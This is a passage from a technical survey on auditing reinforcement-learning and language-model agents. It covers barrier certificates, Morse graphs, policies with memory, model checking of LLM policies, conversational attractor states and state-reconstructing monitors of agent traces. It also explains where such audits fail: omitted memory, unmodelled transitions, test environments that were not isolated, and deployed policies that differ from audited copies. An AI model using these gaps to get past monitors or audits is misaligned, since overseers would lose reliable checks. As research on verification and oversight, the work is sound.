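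Suppose that near a shelf, the network makes the robot drive forward with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the exact position. Driving forward hits the shelf, and every other action keeps the robot in the same region. The probability of a collision within ten steps is at most 1 − 0.97^10, or about 0.26. If the robot stays where the probability of driving forward is 0.01, the collision probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.10. Splitting the region would narrow this gap but add more states.

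Bacci and Parker proved by induction on k that the interval model's worst-case probability of failing within k steps is never below the true probability. With no steps left, a state has failed only if its region counts as failed. For each further step, the true action probabilities lie inside the intervals, so the worst case over the intervals covers them. They computed the intervals with mixed-integer programming, which can represent the bend in each neuron's activation function exactly, and solved the interval model with a probabilistic model checker.

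In later work on such finite models, the predicate abstraction of Vinzent and colleagues adds a lower bound on the failure probability. Other researchers learn the finite model from data and estimate how far its transitions differ from the environment's. In the position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) supports this approach but warns that current error estimates often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a delivery agent discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there.

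### Functions that certify safety

An auditor can avoid listing states or regions by finding a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(s) is at least 0 in every state.
2. B(s) is at least 1 in every dangerous state.
3. In every other state, the average value of B after one step is no higher than B(s).

The probability of ever reaching danger from a state s₀ is then at most B(s₀). If many runs start from s₀ and each stops when it reaches danger, the third condition ensures that the average of B over all runs never rises above B(s₀). B is at least 1 for each run that has reached danger and at least 0 for the others, so the share of runs that have reached danger never exceeds B(s₀), however long the runs last.

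The values of a barrier function B along a run form a supermartingale, meaning that they do not rise on average. For example, the warehouse robot leaves state 3 for the charging dock with probability 0.03, for the wrong aisle with probability 0.01 and for state 1 otherwise. If B is 0 at the dock, 1 in the wrong aisle and the trap, and 0.3 in the working loop, its average after the robot leaves state 3 is 0.96 · 0.3 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.298. This is below 0.3, so the robot enters the wrong aisle with a probability of at most 0.3. The true probability is 0.25. If B were 0.2 in the working loop, the average would be 0.202, which is above 0.2, so the check would fail.

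The same method works for continuous states, but persistent noise makes it harder to apply. Suppose the robot is on the centre line, with shelves 2 metres away on either side, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts it at every step. If the noise is normally distributed, the robot will eventually hit a shelf, so no function can prove that the probability of a collision over all time is below 1. Over a limited time, the auditor can allow the average to rise by a small amount c per step, which gives a bound of B(s₀) + c·k after k steps.

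For B(x) = x²/4, the average after one step is

(0.25x² + 0.01)/4 ≤ B(x) + 0.0025

If the robot starts on the centre line, the probability that it hits a shelf within 60 steps is therefore at most 0.15. The true probability is far below one in a billion, because the shelves are about 17 standard deviations from the robot's usual position. The bound is correct but nearly useless here, and a better choice of B would give a much lower bound.

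For complicated policies, the function is usually a neural network too. As *VeRecycle* (2025) describes, a program trains the network to meet the conditions, searches for states where the network violates them, adds those states to the training data and repeats. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) lists several ways to search, including testing the conditions on a grid with a safety margin based on how fast the function can change between grid points. This brings back the problem that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead uses straight-line bounds like those in the steering example.

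Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates move the difficulty from the policy to the certificate without removing it. According to Delgrange, such methods either need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale to large problems.

### A certificate from the value function

Certificates can also cover what an agent does repeatedly, such as returning to its loading point. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, a May 2026 preprint by Abate, Contro and colleagues, shows how to get such a certificate from the value function, which reinforcement learning already estimates. The value function V(s) is the average discounted reward that the agent collects from state s onwards.

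To prove that the robot without the slip keeps loading forever, the auditor needs a function W that is never negative. W must fall on average by at least some fixed amount in every state except the loading state, where it may rise. The robot must also never leave the set of states that the proof covers. W cannot fall forever without becoming negative, so the robot must keep returning to the loading state.

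To find W, give the robot a reward of 1 for each step in the loading state and none elsewhere. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total reward can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Abate and colleagues define W(s) as this maximum minus V(s):

| State | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (loading) | 3.69 | 6.31 |
| 2 (driving) | 2.99 | 7.01 |
| 3 (unloading) | 3.32 | 6.68 |
| 5 or 6 (trap) | 0 | 10 |

W falls from state 2 to state 3 and again from state 3 to state 1, so the proof works for the loop. In the trap, W stays at 10, and the proof correctly fails.

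The theorem also covers continuous states, provided the average wait until the next rewarded event has an upper limit. For some properties, the reward also depends on which sets of states the policy never leaves, but a second version needs only a description of the desired behaviour.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with random transitions. They computed V by solving its equations and confirmed the results with PRISM. These tests support the theorem, but a model checker can already handle a grid world of this kind. In a continuous environment, training would give only an estimate of V, and a small error could violate the conditions in some states, so someone would still have to check them in every state. The certificate also requires success with probability 1, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would rule out a certificate.

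### Finding the attractors of a robot controller

To find where a robot settles without choosing a target in advance, an auditor can use a Morse graph. Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, a conference paper, build one as follows:

1. Divide the space of states into cells.
2. Simulate the robot for a short time from every corner of every cell.
3. Draw a ball around each endpoint, large enough that together the balls cover every place the cell's other states could reach.
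4. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that these balls touch.
5. Group cells that can all reach one another, and record which groups lead to which.

The groups with no exit to another group contain the attractors. If a cell can reach only one of these groups, every state in the cell ends up there. If it can reach several, the outcome can't be determined at this resolution.

The size of the balls depends on a constant L, which limits how far apart two nearby states can move relative to their starting distance. For the noiseless robot on the centre line, L is 0.5, because every distance halves. For the cell from 0.4 to 0.6, the method uses a radius of 0.5 · 0.2/2 = 0.05. The corners go to 0.2 and 0.3, and the balls around them cover everything from 0.15 to 0.35. If L is too small, the graph may miss real transitions. A policy that jumps abruptly from one action to another may have no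 finite L.

The researchers compared the graph with a neural network trained to outline the basin of a known goal. The table shows how much of the true basin each found, and how many simulation steps it used. LQR is a standard formula for controlling a system near a target, and the mixed controller switches from a learned policy to LQR:

| System and controller | Dimensions | Basin found, Morse graph | Basin found, network | Steps, Morse graph | Steps, network |
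|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 2 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 6.6 million | 667 million |
| Pendulum, learned | 2 | 98.5% | 30.2% | 6.6 million | 342 million |
| Car, learned | 3 | 100% | 91.5% | 520 million | 705 million |
| Car, LQR | 3 | 0% | 7.6% | 520 million | 9.9 million |
| Double pendulum, LQR | 4 | 96.4% | 89.1% | 1.1 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Double pendulum, mixed | 4 | 98.8% | 13.8% | 2.1 billion | 533 million |

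The graph did especially well for learned controllers. For the car with LQR, however, the cells were too coarse, and the method merged 74% of the space into a single group. This result is uninformative but not unsafe, because the method did not label any failing start as a success. The network did mislabel some failing starts as successes for this car.

Going from two dimensions to four increased the number of steps from millions to billions. The reduction in steps relative to the network is less certain, because a later paper by the same group reports only 120,000 steps for the pendulum with LQR.

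### When only recorded runs are available

The balls guarantee that the graph contains every real transition, but only if the auditor can simulate the robot from any state. With a fixed set of recordings, someone first has to fit a model of the motion. The preprint *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (Rivas, Kalies and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this can go wrong. It uses 50 recorded runs of a two-dimensional system with two stable states and divides the space into 128 × 128 cells. The correct graph has three groups, one for each stable state and one for the boundary between their basins.

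A standard statistical model gave 19 groups because it assumes smooth motion, while the real system's motion changes abruptly at certain thresholds. Rivas and colleagues instead fitted a model with four separate laws of motion and recovered a graph with the correct structure. They also prove that if the model's error is at most δ, and δ is small compared with the cells, enlarging every predicted region by δ restores the guarantee. But the largest error in places the robot never visited cannot be determined from recordings alone.

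For robots with many joints, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, compress each state into two numbers before drawing the graph. A neural network learns the compression, and another learns how the two numbers change over time. The method then predicts whether a starting state leads to success. Here precision and recall refer to predicted successes, whereas Dash's figures referred to predicted failures:

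| Robot | Dimensions | Training runs | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 1,024 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 1,440 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 1,000 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Hand with three fingers | 96 | 3,072 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |

The humanoid runs came from a simulator and the hand data from a real robot. Most starts succeed anyway, which makes the results in the last two rows less impressive. When the researchers compressed the humanoid's state to three numbers instead of two, the method predicted success everywhere, so its precision of 89% means that about 89% of the test starts succeeded.

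With two numbers, the method would predict about 81 of those 89 successes. But a precision of 91% means it would also predict success for about 8 of the 11 failures, so an auditor looking for dangerous starts would miss most of them. The pendulum results are much better evidence, because a method that predicted success everywhere would be right at most 35% of the time.

The compression also weakens the mathematical guarantee, which now applies only to the learned model, not to the robot. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the basin is not conservative. The recordings must also include enough starts near the boundary between success and failure, or the method may find only one attractor. The researchers restarted every trial that found fewer than two attractors.

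*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from February, extends the method to video. It reduces each image to a black-and-white outline of the robot and compresses several consecutive images together, since a single image does not show speed. The researchers trained each model on one graphics card and tested it only in simulation. With three numbers per state, every starting state that the method labelled a success for the humanoid robot did lead to success, but it labelled 27% of the successful starting states as failures.

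This is more useful for a safety audit than predicting success everywhere, although it scores lower on the usual combined measure of precision and recall (0.84 against 0.94). When Aladin and colleagues trained the model on images with added noise, its score fell to 0.30.

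## Policies with memory and language-model agents

An agent with a memory can act differently on two visits to the same place, so the state of the environment no longer determines its action. The auditor then has to build the graph from pairs (s, m), where s is the state of the environment and m is the content of the memory. (The pricing agents also had a memory, but it held only the last prices, which already were the state.)

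Suppose the agent observes O(s) and updates its memory by a fixed rule f. The joint chain is then

P((s, m), (s′, f(m, O(s)))) = Σ_a π(a|O(s), m) · P(s′|s, a)

and transitions to any other memory have a probability of 0.

### A robot with one bit of memory

Take a robot that moves between an aisle and a charging dock. From the aisle it always drives to the dock. At the dock, its action depends on one bit. If the bit is 0, the robot stays and sets the bit to 1. If the bit is 1, it drives to the aisle and sets the bit back to 0. The environment has two states, but the graph has four:

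(aisle, 0) → (dock, 0) → (dock, 1) → (aisle, 0)

(aisle, 1) → (dock, 1)

The only attractor is the loop of three states, in which the robot spends two steps at the dock for every step in the aisle. An auditor who clears the memory before each query would get a different graph, in which the aisle leads to the dock and the dock leads to itself. The robot would then appear to stay at the dock forever.

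An auditor who counts transitions in a trace without recording the bit makes a different error. Half of the steps from the dock lead to the aisle, so the auditor would estimate the probability of that transition as 0.5. The estimated chain gives the right share of time at the dock, two thirds, but it gives a one-in-four chance that a visit lasts three steps or more, although every visit lasts exactly two.

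Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states in the graph. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. If that list holds 64 numbers of 32 bits each, the network can have about 10^616 different memories for every state of the environment.

An auditor can check whether a memory affects behaviour without knowing how the network stores it. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, gives the agent two different histories, then presents the same observation and compares the probabilities of its actions:

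d = Σ_a |π(a after history 1) − π(a after history 2)|

If the history makes no difference, d is 0. If the agent never takes the same action after both histories, d is 2, as it is for the robot at the dock.

In one of Galozy's grid worlds, an agent can make a detour to learn which of two places holds the reward. A policy that uses this information has a d of 2, and one that always heads for the same place has a d of 0. When that place held the reward 90% of the time, the second policy earned a high reward. When the odds were reversed, its reward fell sharply, while the first policy's reward was stable. However, a d of 0 applies only to the histories the auditor tried.

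### Replacing a network's memory with a few states

Since the 1990s, researchers have extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. An automaton has a short list of memory states and a rule for moving between them. A typical procedure is:

1. Run the network on many input sequences and record the hidden state at every step.
2. Group similar hidden states into clusters.
3. For each cluster and input, record the network's output and the next cluster.
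4. If the same cluster and input lead to different outputs or clusters, split the cluster.
5. Merge clusters that always lead to the same outputs.

A network that controls the dock robot might store 64 numbers, but two clusters of hidden states would be enough to reproduce its behaviour. The auditor can then combine the automaton built from these clusters with the transition model and find every cycle and basin as before. These results describe the automaton and may not hold for the network, which may respond differently to hidden states that never occurred in the recordings.

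### Loops in memory and environment

In a February 2026 preprint, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues follow the hidden state directly and treat it and the environment as one system, as in the joint chain above. They trained agents on random 10×10 mazes, where the agent sees only the 3×3 cells around it, and on video games from the Procgen benchmark, where it sees the screen. For memory, the agents used simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units or the newer Mamba design. Some learned by gradient descent and others by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights.

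Each agent faced the same maze or game level several times in a row. After each attempt it went back to the start but kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned. After a few attempts, its hidden state followed the same closed loop every time, ending within about 0.00001 of where it had begun.

Because a computer stores the hidden state with finite precision, the combined state of the environment and memory must eventually repeat if nothing involves chance. The more informative findings are that these agents repeat so soon and that they return to the loop after a disturbance. To measure the return, Li and colleagues ran a second copy of each agent with a tiny change and tracked the distance between the two over 1,000 steps. The distance shrank on average for trained networks and grew for random ones.

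Their explanation is that the memory contracts. Suppose the distance between two copies' memories shrinks by at least 10% each time both copies receive the same observation. After an attempt of 20 steps, the distance is at most about 12% of the original. If every attempt presents the same observations, all memories in the contracting region therefore converge to a single loop.

The proof takes the observations as given, although the agent's own actions produce them. The researchers therefore started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and replayed the same recorded sequence of observations in each run. Many runs settled into loops, but in most of these loops the network would have chosen different actions from those in the recording. A real agent would then have seen something else and left the loop. Studying the memory alone can suggest attractors that the joint system does not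 have.

Another experiment confirms that the memory has to be part of the state. The researchers gave agents in a maze part of the memory that belongs to the best route and randomised the rest. This change in memory alone, with the same maze and network, reduced the most common time to settle on that route from about 250 steps to about 50.

The loops were less stable in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving opponents change what the agent sees. After a disturbance, the memory sometimes took a long time to settle. All the tasks restart regularly, which encourages repetition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents in continuous tasks may behave differently.

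This method finds structure by sampling, so it is closer to behavioural testing than to enumeration. It can show that an agent has a particular loop, but it cannot rule out others.

### Testing whether the state is complete

An auditor may also leave out part of the environment. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, a journal paper, proposes a test for this. If the recorded state is complete, earlier records should not help to predict the next one. The test works as follows:

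1. Train a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. Take its errors and fit two linear models to them, one with only the current observation and action, the other with the two previous pairs as well.
3. Compare the mean squared errors of the two models, E_current and E_history, on data that neither has seen.

The Markov Violation Score is

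MVS = (E_current − E_history) / E_current

with negative values set to 0. A score of 0.4 means that the history removes 40% of the remaining error.

Mysore tested the score on CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. When a trained agent observed positions and velocities, the score was 0.00. Without the velocities it was 0.42, because the agent needs two positions to work out a velocity. Removing the velocities also reduced the average reward from 500 to 43, and giving the agent the two previous observations restored it to 500.

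The score is much less reliable in general. In the main experiment, Mysore added noise to the agent's observations in 16 combinations of task and training algorithm. The noise at each time step depended partly on the noise at the previous one, and strengthening this dependence should have raised the score. The score rose in seven combinations but fell in eight. Mysore attributes this to the random forest, which can learn the noise pattern in step 1 if there are few variables and the agent's movements are regular, leaving nothing for step 2 to detect.

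The score was also near zero for all agents that acted at random, despite the same noise. The noise made these observations incomplete too, so the low scores are missed violations, although Mysore takes them as evidence that the score does not raise false alarms. The score also missed the violation on CartPole without velocities, where a random agent scored 0.002. A high score is therefore a good reason to add variables to the state, but a score near zero does not prove that the state is complete.

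The score also doesn't detect memory in the agent. At the dock, "stay" always leads to the dock and "drive" always leads to the aisle. The current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so the dock robot would score 0 whether or not the auditor knows about its bit. To detect the bit, the auditor would have to test whether history helps predict the action.

### The context window as a state

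Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probabilities of the next token depend only on the text in the context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, point out that such a model is therefore a Markov chain whose states are the possible contexts. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K positions, there are about T^K of them. For 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, that is

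(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only plausible text, which gives about T·b^(K−1) contexts if b tokens could sensibly follow at each point. Even if b is 10, that is about 10^1004 contexts.

A complete list of reachable states would not help much. If the model gives every token a positive probability, it can get from any full window to any other, so all full windows form a single recurrent class, whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Harmless and dangerous models differ in how likely each window is and how long it takes to reach. If the model instead always picks the most likely token and never stops, each context has one successor and the text must eventually repeat, though possibly not for a very long time.

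The state of a language-model agent also includes more than its context, because the agent can use tools and change files. If the agent saves a note and reads it after the original text has left the context window, the file is part of its memory. The contents of a database or another agent's memory can serve as memory in the same way.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, describes states made up of the task's progress, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded". These labels keep the number of abstract states small but may merge situations in which the agent acts differently. A more detailed description leaves less data for each decision, as in Pal and Bhattacharya's purchasing log.

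Two recent papers estimate a Markov chain from an agent's traces. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), the chain ends in either success or failure, so an auditor can compute the probability of success within any number of steps without running the agent again. The method also checks how well the chain fits the traces. *ATLAS* (2026) first uses a language model to group similar actions and observations, then learns a chain from the groups. Its main example is an agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses. Both methods summarise traces, so if the traces leave out something the agent remembers, the chain can be wrong in the same way as the one for the dock robot.

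### Model checking in small games

An auditor can compute the exact chain if the language model has no memory between decisions and the environment is small. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to do this. The language model chooses every action, whereas in the later experiment language models wrote the weights of small networks. For each reachable state, the program writes a new prompt with the rules and the current values, sends it to the model and converts the answer into an action. Storm then checks the resulting chain.

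The researchers tested five small open models and compared them with trained networks:

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | States | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | States | Stock market: goes bankrupt | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 6 | 0.98 | 17 | Unfinished after 5 hours | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 11 | 0.97 | 17 | 0.15 | 691 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 11 | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 48 |
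| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 11 | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| Trained network | 0 | 252 | 0.18 | 14 | 0 | 130 |

The probability of 0 for Mistral on Frozen Lake comes from a chain with only four states, too few to reach the goal, since any route there from the start passes through at least seven cells. A policy that always answers "up" would slide back and forth along the top row forever and produce a chain of exactly this size, with four states and ten transitions. The zeros in the stock market are equally ambiguous, because an agent that never buys anything cannot go bankrupt. A safety query therefore has to be paired with one about completing the task.

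In the taxi game, each language model's chain has as many transitions as states, so every state has only one successor, and one ordinary run would have given the same answer as the exact method. The exact method is more useful for a result such as Llama's 0.15, which would have taken many runs to estimate.

The method is too slow for all but very small problems. Llama's 691 states took 678 seconds, about one second each, compared with two milliseconds per state for the largest chain in the 2022 study of COOL-MC. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for 17 states.

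These chains were actually computed, but they describe a narrow kind of agent. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. With another seed, a model might choose differently in some states, and the auditor would then need a new chain. The method also does not cover agents that remember earlier steps.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to the generated text itself. A bound is essential because even ten candidate tokens at each of ten steps give ten billion possible texts.

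### Where paraphrases and conversations end up

When the state space is too large to compute, researchers can feed a model's output back to it many times and see where the outputs settle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each round depends only on the text from the previous one, so the texts are the states of a chain.

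Instead of producing ever new versions, the models tended to alternate between two. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one round, that it "acts as a protection" in the next, and then went back to the first wording. To measure this, the researchers compared each text with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_{i−2})

where d is the share of characters that differ, roughly speaking. If the model alternates perfectly, τ is 1. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini on English sentences. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or models from round to round. They suggest that it arises because a text is also a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase, and they found similar values for translating back and forth.

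A model that stopped changing the text would also have a τ of 1, so the score alone does not prove a cycle. The comparisons between all pairs of rounds are better evidence, because texts from even rounds resemble one another more than they resemble texts from odd rounds.

Conversations are harder to describe because each reply depends on everything before it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) recorded 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and compared the final replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies moved towards a region typical of that model. Claude Haiku, for instance, often ended up commenting on the conversation itself.

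Their score for how separate these regions are does not support this conclusion. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they take values above 1 as evidence of separation. But if D is the distance between the centres of the two groups, and W_A and W_B are their spreads, the score is

S = (D² + W_A + W_B) / W_A

which is always above 1 unless the other model's replies are all identical and have the same centre. Two models with exactly the same final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models in the study score less than that. Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which ended in similar regions with different random seeds and also when the models had no assigned side to argue.

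Where a model ends up also depends on its partner. The researchers paired different models and measured how far each one moved from where it ended up with its own copy towards where its partner ended up with its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano covered 67% of that distance on average, and Claude Haiku only 27%. Most models also moved a long way in other directions. Testing a model with its own copy is therefore not enough to predict where it will end up with another model.

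Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 repeatedly moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. The paraphrase and conversation studies both summarise traces. They found recurring end states from the starts they tried, but neither can prove that a trace would stay in one after its last recorded turn.

### Reconstructing the state before judging an action

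In office work, the same action can be harmless or forbidden depending on what came before. Sending a campaign draft to a marketing platform is routine, unless the agent has copied internal prices into it. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether auditors notice the difference. It pairs each of 100 traces that end in a violation with a harmless trace that ends in the same action.

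The auditor is a language model that first reconstructs the relevant state from the earlier steps and available records. The state includes the content the agent has gathered, where it is sending that content and which approvals it has. The auditor then decides whether the final action would break the rules in that state. It detected 96% of the violations, compared with 9% for an auditor that saw only the final action, and passed 94% of the harmless traces.

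The 9% is low partly because the researchers kept only violations that no single action reveals, so it does not estimate how many violations such an auditor would miss in practice. The comparison between safeguards is more informative. A set of rules applied to all the earlier steps, without reconstructing the state, still missed 92% of the violations, while GuardAgent, an existing system that reasons about the whole trace, missed 39%. An auditor with the full history therefore also has to work out which facts in it matter.

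Cong and colleagues also audited a company's marketing agent over four weeks. Judged by outcomes, it completed 92% of its tasks and broke the rules in 8%. But in the state-based audit, 61% of the risky traces still contained an unresolved violation. Part of the gap comes from violations that had not yet caused harm, such as an unsent draft containing restricted information. The researchers replayed the flagged actions in an isolated copy of the system and counted only those that led to a violation there. The audit typically took 0.43 seconds per action and cost about a quarter of a cent.

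This method uses the state to judge a trace but does not compute a transition graph. It can detect the draft with internal prices once the agent has written it but cannot determine whether an agent that has never written such a draft could write one.

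## Whether the audited model matches the deployed agent

A model checker's result is exact for the transition model and policy that the auditor supplies, but the deployed system may differ from either. The warehouse may have a slippery floor that nobody modelled. The robot may run a different policy from the one the auditor queried, or the policy may have kept learning since the audit.

### How an error in the transition model grows

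Let P̂ be the transition probabilities in the auditor's model, with the policy already fixed, and let P be the true ones. The largest error in a single step, measured as for merged states, is

e = max over s of ½ · Σ_{s′} |P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)|

If the robot slips from state 3 with probability 0.01 and the model leaves the slip out, e is 0.01.

To see how this affects a longer run, imagine two robots that start in the same state, one moving according to P and the other according to P̂. In every state, the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − e. We can therefore link the robots' random draws so that both go to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e, while each still follows its own probabilities. After T steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^T. As long as they stay together, any event happens to both or to neither. The probability of an event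 within T steps therefore differs between the model and reality by at most

1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T·e

For the missing slip and 60 steps, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.6. The actual error in the probability of entering state 4 is 0.18. The bound is loose because it assumes that the model could be wrong at every step, when it is wrong only in state 3. An auditor who knows where the errors may be can use

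Σ_s v(s) · e(s)

where e(s) is the error in state s and v(s) is the average number of times the robot leaves s within T steps, according to the auditor's own model. The robot leaves state 3 twenty times in 60 steps, so this bound is 0.2. It also indicates where better measurements would help most, because an error in a state that the agent hardly ever visits does little damage.

Some systems spend a random amount of time in each state instead of moving in regular steps. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) derives bounds for such systems from a finite-horizon bound on chains that move in regular steps. The auditor also needs a tolerance for how quickly the system leaves each state.

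### Why the bound fails in the long run

As with merged states, no bound based on e alone can cover eventual outcomes. Leaving out a slip with probability 0.01, or even one in a billion, changes the probability that the robot ever enters the trap from 1 to 0.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study these jumps in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, using a distance between states. The distance ranges from 0, when two states behave identically as far as the labels show, to at most 1. If it is 0.05, the probabilities of eventually reaching a given label from the two states differ by at most 0.05. In their example, two pairs of states start at a distance of 0.05. A tiny change in the transition probabilities raises one pair's distance slightly, while the other pair's jumps to 1.

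The same thing happens if we label only the robot's trap and compare the working loop with a robot that is permanently switched off. Without the slip, neither robot ever enters the trap, so the distance is 0, but any slip makes it 1.

Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a particular distance can jump. In their experiments, this check required little computation beyond that needed for the distance. An auditor who wants to merge two states can therefore check whether the merger depends on having exactly the right probabilities. If the distance cannot jump, small enough errors in the probabilities have small effects on it, but the auditor still has to work out how small the errors must be.

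Bounds for eventual outcomes exist, but they have to use more information than e. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) shows that one of them is tight. The sum over visits gives a bound if every run eventually ends. For example, the robot that goes from state 3 to the charging dock with probability 0.03 and to the wrong aisle with probability 0.01 spends an average of 25 steps in state 3 before reaching either. If the error in state 3 is at most 0.001, the probability of ending in the wrong aisle is off by at most 25 · 0.001 = 0.025, provided that the robot never leaves the dock or the wrong aisle once it gets there.

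The rarer the exits, the more accurate the model has to be. If the probability of exiting to the dock is three in a billion and to the wrong aisle one in a billion, the robot still has a 25% chance of ending in the trap. If the probability for the wrong aisle rises to two in a billion, that chance becomes 40%. The auditor needs an accurate ratio of the two probabilities, which a small absolute error in each does not guarantee.

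### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Bacci and Parker used intervals for a policy's action probabilities. An auditor who is unsure of the environment's probabilities can do the same with an interval Markov chain, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each arrow. The checker calculates the worst case by using the values within these limits that make the trap most likely, in each state at each step, then repeats the calculation with the values that make it least likely. If the true probabilities lie within the limits, the true answer lies between the two results. Because the values can differ from step to step, this also holds for a floor that gradually becomes more slippery, as long as the probabilities stay within the limits.

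Suppose that an auditor has watched the robot leave state 3 three hundred times without a slip. By the 3/n rule, the slip probability is between 0 and 0.01 with 95% confidence:

| Limits on the slip | Enters the wrong aisle within 60 steps | Ever enters the wrong aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.18 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.33 | 1 |

In the first row, the auditor has a usable answer for 60 steps but none for the long run. More clean observations would lower the upper limit but never bring it to 0, so there would still be no long-run answer. In the second row, the auditor knows that the slip is possible. The robot is then certain to enter the wrong aisle eventually, after an average of between 150 and 3,000 steps.

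Intervals work better if the robot can end up in several places. With a slip probability between 0.005 and 0.015 and a docking probability between 0.02 and 0.04, the chance of ending in the trap is between 11% and 43%.

A large model needs a higher confidence level for each interval. If an auditor estimates 1,000 intervals with 95% confidence each, about 50 of them may be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the auditor can require 99.995% confidence in each, which raises the upper limit after n clean observations from 3/n to about 9.9/n.

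Probability intervals don't help with a transition that the modeler overlooked, because its lower and upper limits are both 0. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some supposedly isolated test environments were not isolated, Anadolu Agency reported. A transition model of the environments as intended would have classed the outside systems as unreachable, though this is an inference and not a reported finding.

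Behavioural tests on the real system avoid this problem, while tests in a simulator share it.

### Whether the queried policy is the one in use

Even with a perfect transition model, the auditor needs the right policy, its state variables, the states that can occur and an interface for querying the policy. A missing variable can invalidate the audit without warning. If the interface sets that variable to a default value, the auditor sees only the policy's responses for that value, as with the robot whose memory the auditor cleared before each query.

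The list of reachable states can be much shorter than the list of all combinations. If two pricing agents each store the last pair of prices, which has 225 possible values, only 225 of the 225 · 225 = 50,625 combinations can occur, because both agents saw the same prices.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest that an authority could get access to a policy through disclosure rules or a sandbox, but they do not explain how it could verify that the policy it queried is the one used in the market.

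An auditor can compare the audited and deployed model files using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. If the owner's server reports the same hash as the auditor's copy, the files are the same. The auditor still has to trust the server's report and check the surrounding software, because a rule that caps prices after the policy chooses them, for example, would change the agent without changing the file.

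The auditor can also compare the policy with deployment records by submitting recorded states to it and checking whether it returns the recorded actions. For deterministic policies, one mismatch proves that something differs. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the 3/n rule implies with 95% confidence that the two policies differ in less than 1% of deployment decisions. However, the records of a robot in its working loop cover only three of its eight states, so they provide no evidence that the deployed robot would respond to the wrong aisle in the same way as the auditor's copy. Records cannot confirm the policy's identity in off-path states, where a structural audit is most useful. The auditor can put the deployed robot into a few of these states and watch what it does, which amounts to a behavioural test.

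### An accurate record and a wrong description

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a single-author preprint from September, separates the accuracy of a record from the description of a policy. Liu trained eight small networks on CartPole and eight on Acrobot, in which an agent has to swing up a two-jointed arm. Each training event went into a chain of hashes:

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, record_t)

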